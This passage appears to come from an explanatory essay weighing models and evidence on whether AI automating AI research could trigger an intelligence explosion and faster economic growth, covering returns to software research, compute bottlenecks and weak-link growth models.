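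That conclusion depends on whether effort is measured per doubling or per unit of computing power. If chips doubled every two years for those 43 years, they improved about three million-fold, so the last doubling added far more units of computing power than the first. Effort rose only 18-fold, so the effort needed for each additional unit fell by a factor of about 165,000. Bostrom defined recalcitrance per unit, and by that definition it fell almost as quickly as he assumed. Putting the corrected figure into his model lowers the growth exponent p from 2 to about 1.8, still well above the 1 needed for an explosion.

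The 18-fold rise in effort weakens Bostrom's model only slightly if intelligence is proportional to computing power. It weakens the model much more if Thorstad's last argument is right and intelligence rose only linearly, because each added unit of intelligence then took 18 times as much effort. So the dispute over Moore's law is mainly about how to measure intelligence.

### Replies to Thorstad

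Progress need not slow as ideas get harder to find, because the number and ability of researchers may grow too. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also doubles the amount of research that AI can do in a month. Each doubling will take three-quarters as long as the one before. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, it will take 1.5 times as long. Thorstad's examples from medicine and farming show that research gets harder, but to predict a slowdown we need to compare that rise in difficulty with the growth in research effort, which economists have tried to estimate for AI.

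Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, reply by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They think the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, is supported by better arguments and is less vulnerable to the objections. This is a fair answer to Thorstad's point about the burden of proof, since a weaker claim needs less evidence, but it gives up much of what made the original claim extraordinary.

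In a discussion of the paper, its defenders and a critic disagreed about how much extra copies of an AI researcher would increase research output. The defenders imagined a talented engineer called Ava. A laboratory that hires more people eventually has to accept weaker candidates, while one that could duplicate Ava would get someone equally good each time, and the copies could learn different skills. The critic expected the benefits to shrink after the first few copies, because a company of Avas would share all of her blind spots. If research output grew only with the square root of the number of copies, the 100,000 in the overhang example would do the work of about 316. That would still be a large research group, but the jump would be much less sudden.

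The bottleneck argument is compatible with very rapid change. In Thorstad's example, a process can still run ten times faster even if one-tenth of it cannot be improved. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a similar speedup, with about a century of technological progress in a decade, once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers. They think this would happen even if AI did not improve its own software in a loop and developers soon stopped adding computing power. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on the philosophers' criticisms, describes the most extreme takeoffs as "highly improbable" but rapid changes that matter for safety as credible.

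Thorstad's arguments are therefore much stronger against the event view than against the period view. A tenfold speed-up limited by factories and experiments would fall short of a jump to superintelligence within days, but it would fit the period view well.

### What AI has tested so far

AI development up to October 2026 counts against some parts of the event view. Developers have released a long series of systems, each somewhat better than the last, and millions of people used the weaker ones. Several rival companies have stayed near the front. Both facts fit Christiano's and Hanson's expectations better than the idea that one obscure project would leap ahead.

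Training language models on a large share of the public internet was a fairly direct test of Bostrom's suggestion about reading. The models became far more capable, but over years and with ever more computing power. Yudkowsky's scenario also wrongly placed protein-structure prediction after the arrival of a general intelligence that improves itself. AlphaFold 2 achieved it as a specialised program that people designed.

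The evidence on hardware overhang, meaning idle computers that a new program could use at once, is mixed. Developers have had to build huge new data centres to make their best systems, so no idle stock existed beforehand. But those data centres could now create an overhang. If someone discovered a method that needed a thousandth of the computing power, they could run a thousand times as much AI on the same machines.

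The central premise of the event view is untested. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, but people still direct it, so nobody has seen how quickly a system improves when it does nearly all the work itself. Smooth progress up to that point is good evidence about AI that humans improve, but weaker evidence about what follows. In Fermi's reactor, the neutron count also levelled off each time the control rod was pulled out further, until the last twelve inches.

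## When AI research by AI speeds itself up

AI does not yet do nearly all the work of AI research, so economists estimate the strength of the loop from research that people have already done. Most of them start from a model of how new ideas arise, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and which Ord writes as:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that can be done with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them pursue the same ideas. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient, the same researchers then improve it by half as large a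 percentage each year.

A human team of fixed size would therefore improve software by a smaller percentage each year. Software has kept improving quickly because AI companies have kept hiring researchers and buying computers.

The equation changes if AI supplies the labour. Doubling software efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much research, so L = CA, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Substituting this gives:

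dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C is fixed, this has the familiar form dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if p is above 1, which requires λ > β. Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to software research. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Moravec's equation, with p = 2, is the case where λ = 1 and β = 0, meaning nobody duplicates effort and ideas never get harder to find.

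### Two worked cases

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and p is 1.1, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 93 percent as long as the one before. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and p is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months in both cases.

| Doublings | Gain in efficiency | Months elapsed, r = 1.2 | Months elapsed, r = 0.75 |
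|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 13 | 20 |
| 10 | About 1,000-fold | 22 | 61 |
| 20 | About 1 million-fold | 34 | 303 |

With r at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after 45 months if the generation time could shrink to zero. But the acceleration is mild at first, because efficiency has to rise a thousandfold before its doubling time halves.

With r at 0.75, software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in about five years. When r is below 1, progress slows after AI takes over the research, but it could start out very fast. If a sudden supply of AI labour cut the time for the first doubling to three weeks, software would become a thousand times more efficient in about fourteen months, even as progress slowed.

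The two cases also start at the moment when AI does all the research. Davidson and Houlden (2025) model how quick and how big a software intelligence explosion would be, and they include the gradual automation before that point. As Ord notes, their model mixes human and AI labour, with AI's share rising as it becomes more efficient. Some of the speed-up would then come before full automation.

### Estimates of r

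When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives this from Jones's model. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1.

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from Bloom and colleagues (2020). They found that industries from farming to semiconductors need more and more research to keep growing at the same rate. This shows that β is above 0, but an explosion depends on whether β is larger than λ.

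The chip industry shows why that distinction matters. The 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law is a little over four doublings. Over the same period, chips that doubled in power every two years would have doubled 21 to 22 times. Dividing the doublings in chip power by the doublings in research effort gives an r of about 5, even though chips became much harder to improve. AI designers alone could not exploit those returns, because better chips also need new factories.

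Most of the debate is about software because software needs no factories. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the pace of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth of research effort, using the number of human researchers in the field as a proxy for effort. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which would put r above 1.

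Estimates of software progress differ so widely that they allow almost any conclusion. The table is based on figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected and on the assumption that research effort triples every year. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
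| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at spending and found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. As with chips, though, rising difficulty alone doesn't put r below 1.

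All these estimates come from human research, and AI researchers might duplicate one another's work more than people do. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents in parallel solves more problems in a given time but does much less to help them solve harder ones. In some experiments, the gains on harder problems quickly level off. If λ were 0.3 for AI researchers instead of 0.6, an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.6. Naam concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like, and better ways of dividing up the work could raise λ again.

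### Whether more researchers can replace more experiments

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. Researchers test an idea by training a trial model with it and seeing whether the model does better. If the supply of computing power is fixed, a million AIs doing research have to share what a few thousand people use now. They might make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones, or they might have to wait for computing power to become available.

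Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input can replace another. The table shows how much effective research a company would get by adding labour while its computing power for experiments stayed the same. It gives the two inputs equal weight.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
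| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and even unlimited labour only doubles output in this example. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and adding labour can raise output without limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies if AI can fully replace human researchers:

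- If σ is above 1, the condition is the original one, r above 1. Whitfill and Wu read earlier estimates as leaving this possible, on mixed evidence.
- If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the work counts, so r times that share must be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

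In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) show how much difference this makes. In their figures, software efficiency grew about 3-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and computing power 3.7-fold. If staff are the only input, r is about 1.3. If computing power is also an input, with σ at 1 and two-thirds of the weight on computing power, r is just under 1. Only labour would grow inside a software loop, so only labour's one-third share of that return would count, and the effective r would be about 0.3.

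To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper over this period relative to researchers' wages. If computing power were a good substitute for researchers, companies should have used much more of it per employee.

Companies did so, and the first version of the analysis gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that estimate is right, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, and the compute objection fails.

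The second version counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of computing power got cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing power. This suggests that labour can't replace experiments, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

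Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. They think the first has better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of companies' training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed the answer completely.

The data on experiments are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power that companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computing went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A constant error would not bias σ, because the regression depends on changes in the ratio, not its level. But if the error changed over the years, both estimates of σ could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, since it effectively assumes that the number of large experiments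 per company stayed constant.

The second version also assumes that AI researchers would be no better than humans at predicting from a small experiment how a large model will behave. If they could get the same information from models a tenth of the size, the same computers could run ten times as many useful experiments. The compute objection therefore depends partly on how well AI systems that can do research alone would make these predictions, which nobody has measured.

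Fixed computing power could also limit the loop when developers put new ideas to use. The gains in the first table of estimates were larger for big models than for small ones, which suggests that many improvements have their full effect only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, capability can't exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms become.

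### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI

The basic model counts research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Ord points out that the model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because improvements only let developers run more copies of an AI that is already as good as a human researcher. He treats the model as a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

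Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the idea that enough weaker researchers can replace a stronger one. In the basic model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

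Suppose a company's staff can supply 1 unit of research work and its AI another unit, and that research tasks are complements with an elasticity of 0.5. Tadepalli's equations then give these results:

| Work AI can supply | Share of tasks AI can do | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 99% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 926 |

If AI can do only half of research tasks, making it a thousand times more efficient only doubles research output, because humans do the other half at their old pace. Extending AI from half of the tasks to 99 percent doesn't raise output if a company can't run more of it, because the same amount of AI labour has to cover nearly twice as many tasks. When AI becomes a thousand times more efficient and can also do 99 percent of the tasks, output rises more than 400-fold.

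An explosion in Tadepalli's model therefore requires two kinds of returns, each a version of r, to be above 1. Efficiency returns measure how many times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles. Capability returns measure how many times research output could double, if AI labour were unlimited, because AI had learned to do more of the tasks. The lower of the two determines the explosion's pace.

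Tadepalli used published estimates of software progress for efficiency. For capability, he used the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that this horizon doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli combined this trend with data on how long different tasks take people, and assumed that very long tasks become rarer in a regular way.

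The central estimate was 3.45 for capability returns (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency returns (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli randomly sampled every input across its range of uncertainty, 49 percent of the draws led to an explosion. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of the draws.

The rate of efficiency progress is the largest single source of uncertainty. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest progress led to an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fifth with the fastest progress did. Knowing this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

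The 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the computing power they would need for experiments and training, so it doesn't address the compute objection. If labour can't replace experiments, the true figure would be lower. The capability estimate also relies on benchmark tasks, mostly in software, and real research may be harder for AI to take over.

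### Multiplying round the loop

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop using elasticities, so they don't have to decide exactly how people, AI and experiments combine. An elasticity of 0.3 means that a 1 percent rise in one quantity raises another by 0.3 percent.

In the basic model, better software helps research in two ways. It directly affects how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI more capable, which speeds up discovery. The strength of the second effect is the product of the elasticities of its steps. If 1 percent better software makes AI 2 percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3 percent, the second effect has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the direct effect has an elasticity of 0.5, the total is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

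The total is p, so growth accelerates when it is above 1. This example matches the first worked case, where λ was 0.6 and β was 0.5. Because the steps multiply, one weak step can stop the acceleration. If the 0.3 fell to 0.1, perhaps because AI researchers had run out of computing power for experiments, the total would drop to 0.7.

Revenue creates further loops, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Davidson and colleagues (2026), in a paper on innovation networks, worked out the general condition for acceleration when several loops feed one another. Suppose a 1 percent rise in software efficiency speeds up software progress by 0.5 percent and the growth of computing power by 0.6 percent, while a 1 percent rise in computing power speeds up its own growth by 0.5 percent and software progress by 0.6 percent. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone.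 But if both rise by 1 percent, the pace of each rises by 1.1 percent, so together they accelerate. These loops run more slowly than a pure software loop because people have to build the chips and power stations.

Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why even a strong software loop might produce only a temporary spurt. First, AI may speed up some parts of model development and not others. If training a model takes two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by no more than half. Second, some improvements have a low ceiling. Code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

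They also separate the narrow capability that helps AI improve algorithms from the broad capability that most other work requires. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could become extraordinarily good at improving AI software, and at similar tasks such as coding and mathematics, without improving nearly as fast at anything else. Hanson (2026), in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, expects something like this. He doubts that large gains in mathematics and coding would soon have huge social effects, because AI has progressed much less in most other jobs.

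*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who is more optimistic about how far the narrow kind could go. He points out that AI became better than the best humans within a few years in fields where computers can check answers and AI can practise thousands of times, such as programming contests. He thinks AI research is one of these fields. Cunningham and colleagues would agree about some of it. A company can quickly test whether a change makes a model run faster, but testing a new design for the model itself takes far longer and costs far more. If further progress depends mainly on new designs, Patel's comparison with programming contests is much weaker.

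### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assumed that r was 1 and estimated that each 1 percent gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. The loop would then sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

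When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

The table repeats the calculation for other gains in research effort over the same 16 points. A loop strength of 1 is the threshold.

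| Total gain in research effort | Gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 1% | 0.1 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.3 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.6 |
| 12-fold | 17% | 1.0 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and experiments give good reason to distrust such reports. METR (2026) measured how long experienced programmers took on tasks with and without AI. Programmers returning from an earlier study took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, which would make them about 1.2 times as fast, but the interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimated reduction was only 4 percent. METR warned that the true effect could be much larger, because the experiment tended to miss the programmers and tasks that AI helped most.

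Kwa (2026), writing for METR, estimated a higher figure from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce. He inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output, provided the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Speeding up researchers also raises research effort by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power.

The assumption about r matters just as much. If software efficiency has been rising tenfold a year instead of threefold, while research effort has been rising threefold, then r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent a point. A fourfold gain would already have passed that threshold, though a twofold gain would not.

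Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop to strengthen as AI improves. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points may understate how much the latest point helped.

Naam estimated in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The fourfold gain in the table implies a much smaller shortfall, less than a factor of two. Naam attributes the weakness to diminishing returns at every step of the loop. He also points to OpenAI's records of its own research, in which AI working without help reached an 80 percent success rate only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes.

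The task records show how far AI was from doing research alone, but a figure for the loop also requires estimates of how much AI has raised total research effort and how much extra effort improves software. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times would mean research effort had risen only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points, well below what Anthropic's staff reported but not far above METR's experimental estimate. Naam's figure is therefore plausible if AI's real contribution has been small, and too pessimistic if Kwa is right. Naam allows that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

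In November 2026, METR published newer evidence from inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

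If that is right, AI is already speeding up its own development considerably. But a self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating even if Anthropic stopped adding computers and staff. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

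Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its measure relies on tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison. Hanson lists other possible explanations, including a one-time jump and companies training models to do well on the benchmarks.

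Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had really doubled, the loop would have passed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, provided the newer model scored less than about five points above Mythos 5. METR considered the answers very weak evidence because staff gave them in informal polls with little thought, and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

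## How faster AI progress would reach the economy and society

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies to companies and economies as well as to computer programs. Suppose a company needs 100 days to develop a product: 80 for design, which AI can speed up, and 20 for physical tests, which it can't.

| Speed-up in design | Days for the whole project | Overall speed-up | Share of time spent on tests |
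|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | 20% |
| 2-fold | 60 | 1.7-fold | 33% |
| 10-fold | 28 | 3.6-fold | 71% |
| 100-fold | 20.8 | 4.8-fold | 96% |
| Unlimited | 20 | 5-fold | 100% |

The company can't develop products more than five times as fast, however good AI gets at design. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement, and a second tenfold improvement saves only another week.

### Weak links

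The last column of the table resembles Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in an industry, its prices fall and it often shrinks as a share of the economy, as agriculture has for generations. Industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending and hold back overall economic growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

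Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a phone today has about 100 million times as many transistors as a person could carry in the early 1970s. Yet information technology makes up less than 5 percent of the American economy, because its price fell almost as fast as its use grew.

Aghion and colleagues showed that an economy can automate nearly everything without growing any faster. If firms automate 2 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, people do only 13 percent of the original tasks after a century and less than 2 percent after two. But growth can stay constant throughout, and workers can still earn about two-thirds of all income. Each wave of automation lets workers concentrate on fewer tasks and do more of each, which raises output at a steady rate. The automated goods become so cheap that people spend only about a third of their income on them.

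This is one possible path, and growth would accelerate if firms instead automated the remaining tasks faster each year. But the example shows how 150 years of automation could coincide with American growth of about 2 percent a year.

### What unlimited software would be worth

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti put numbers on these weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, asked how much output would rise if some part of the economy became infinitely productive overnight and nothing else changed. If that part accounts for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by:

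(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time measuring how well one task can replace another. The table gives the factor by which output would rise.

| What becomes unlimited | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Work that people do at a computer | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Four-fifths of the economy | 80% | 2.0 | 5 | 125 |

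When σ is 0.5, the last row gives the same fivefold limit as the product example. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their main case, so unlimited software would make the country about 1 percent richer, and unlimited office work less than a fifth richer.

The result depends heavily on σ, and it leaves out two things that would raise output further. Office workers whose tasks AI took over would look for other work, which would add labour where it was still scarce. Unlimited thinking would also produce inventions, including better machines for the jobs that AI couldn't yet do.

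### Two forecasts from one model

The full model by Jones and Tonetti includes inventions. Automation raises output, some of which pays for research, and research improves machines until they can take over more tasks. To set the strength of this loop, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950.

They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and to judge how far firms had automated each one. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened. (Productivity here means output that additional labour and capital can't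 account for.)

The chatbot's judgements are the weakest part of the estimate. If firms automated tasks half as fast as the chatbot judged, the machines' minimum lead would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the main historical finding would almost disappear.

Jones and Tonetti simulated two future economies, one where automation continues as before and one where machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

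| | Past trend continues | Every industry becomes like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 |
| When income becomes infinite | After 2100, if ever | Shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

In the first simulation, people in 2060 are only 13 percent richer than they would be if growth never accelerated. Jones and Tonetti also tried three assumptions about whether machines can eventually do everything. In the long run, growth ranges from an explosion to near-stagnation, but the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

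The slow forecast is sensitive to Φ, a number that measures the strength of the whole loop. Growth explodes only if Φ is above 1, and Jones and Tonetti estimate it at 0.95 for the past trend. With population growing by 1 percent a year, the model's eventual growth rate is Φ/(1 − Φ) percent a year, which is 19 percent at that estimate. It would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.90 and 49 percent if Φ were 0.98. In the forecast, growth stays low this century because the economy takes so long to approach its eventual rate.

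The problem with the fast simulation is that its economy grows by 4.2 percent at the start, about twice the actual American rate, so the real economy would have to jump to 4.2 percent growth to follow the simulated path. The figures are also preliminary. By May 2026, the version Jones presented had growth reaching 13 percent in 2040.

### Objections to the weak-link forecasts

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because its author thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model's structure. In the model, research improves machines at every task at once, whereas real companies would direct research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human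 workforce, and no separate loop in which AI improves AI.

Coey is partly right about bottlenecks. When one task holds up everything else, whoever does it can charge a high price, which rewards anyone who finds a way to automate it. But attempts to automate it may still fail. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, gives the example of constructing buildings, which has stayed important and become relatively expensive because nobody has made it much more efficient.

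A stronger objection is that even if weak links limit the final level of output, output can rise enormously before reaching it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes this argument about work that regulation or customers' preferences reserve for people. Suppose AI and robots become infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks but can never do the other 5 percent. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, if the automated tasks account for 95 percent of GDP, output rises 3.6-fold when σ is 0.3 and 20-fold when it is 0.5. If the change took ten years, the economy would grow by about 14 or 35 percent a year, respectively. Either would be the fastest decade of economic growth in history, though growth would then slow.

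The same paper gives explosive growth this century about even odds if AI can do nearly all human work. It warns against high confidence because the models are predicting far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### Software, chip designs and factories

The speed of the transition also depends on which parts of AI development AI can speed up. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

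| Loop | What AI does | What it needs | Rough time for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms and training methods | Computing power for experiments | Hours to months |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Prototypes, and factories that can make the new designs | Months to years |
| Chip production | Helps to build more chips | New factories, machinery, power stations and workers or robots | Years |

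The chip technology loop can use existing factories if they can make the new designs, while the production loop needs much of the physical economy, including mines and electricians.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that progress could still accelerate through the chip loops if the software loop stalled. The chip loops would start more gradually but could eventually become very fast. They would also spread power differently, because a single company could run the software loop inside its own data centres, whereas the production loop would involve many countries and industries.

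Chip production is already growing quickly without much help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. Investors pay for most of this growth because they expect revenue later, but they can't do so indefinitely. An industry that took up 1 percent of the economy and tripled its spending every year would need more than the entire economy's output after a little over four years. Spending could continue to grow at that pace only if AI made the economy itself grow much faster.

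Local politics can also slow construction. In the first three months of 2026, opposition from residents led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects.

### Robots

Faster growth in physical output requires machines that can do physical work. At present, extra machines are worth less and less unless there are more people to operate them. If robots could do every job, including making robots, an economy could grow simply by building more of them. Its growth rate would be:

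growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machinery − rate at which machinery wears out

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, gets 40 cents of output a year from each dollar of capital and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. If robots took over all work without changing these figures, growth would be 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year, so full automation would not be enough to cause explosive growth.

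| Yearly output per dollar of machinery | Growth if people invest 20% | Growth if people invest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 3% | 15% |
| $0.80 | 11% | 35% |
| $1.60 | 27% | 75% |

Growth becomes extreme only if robots also get much cheaper or more productive, or if people put far more of their income into building them. Many new ideas from AI researchers could make robots cheaper, but growth would keep accelerating only if robots kept improving.

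Robots are also a long way from doing every job. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing some work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Driving is a much narrower task, yet Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

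### A century in a decade

Technology could advance very quickly before robots transform the economy. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century's progress in a decade, based on the idea that AI research effort can grow far faster than human research effort.

A simple calculation shows what their forecast requires. It assumes that every doubling of all the research ever done brings the same amount of progress, and that human research effort has been growing by about 4 percent a year. The next table shows how much progress the first decade would bring, measured in years at the old pace.

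| What happens to research effort | Progress in the first decade |
|---|---|
| It keeps growing by 4% a year | 10 years |
| It jumps tenfold, then grows by 4% a year | 44 years |
| It doesn't jump, but grows by 49% a year | 46 years |
| It jumps tenfold, then grows by 49% a year | 100 years |

The assumption already allows for ideas getting harder to find, since each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. Fitting a century of progress into a decade therefore requires a large AI workforce at the start and rapid growth afterwards.

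Growth of 49 percent a year is modest for AI. If companies stopped adding chips and the yearly gain in software efficiency fell from threefold to 1.5-fold, the same computers could still run 50 percent more AI researchers each year. The initial jump is harder to achieve because AI would have to supply nine times as much useful research as all the world's human researchers, in every field, not just software.

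The calculation also treats research as a single quantity, although weak links can slow the whole process. Tadepalli found that efficient AI does little for AI research while people still have to do half the tasks, and other sciences have slow steps too, such as clinical trials. If a fifth of research time went to steps that nobody could shorten, the work would go at most five times as fast, and the first decade would bring at most about 50 years of progress, which would still be extraordinary.

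### Problems that arrive before the help

MacAskill and Moorhouse focus mainly on what a compressed century would contain. Their list of "grand challenges" includes new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, a race to claim resources in space, and digital minds that may deserve moral consideration. It also includes opportunities, such as better ways for people to make decisions together.

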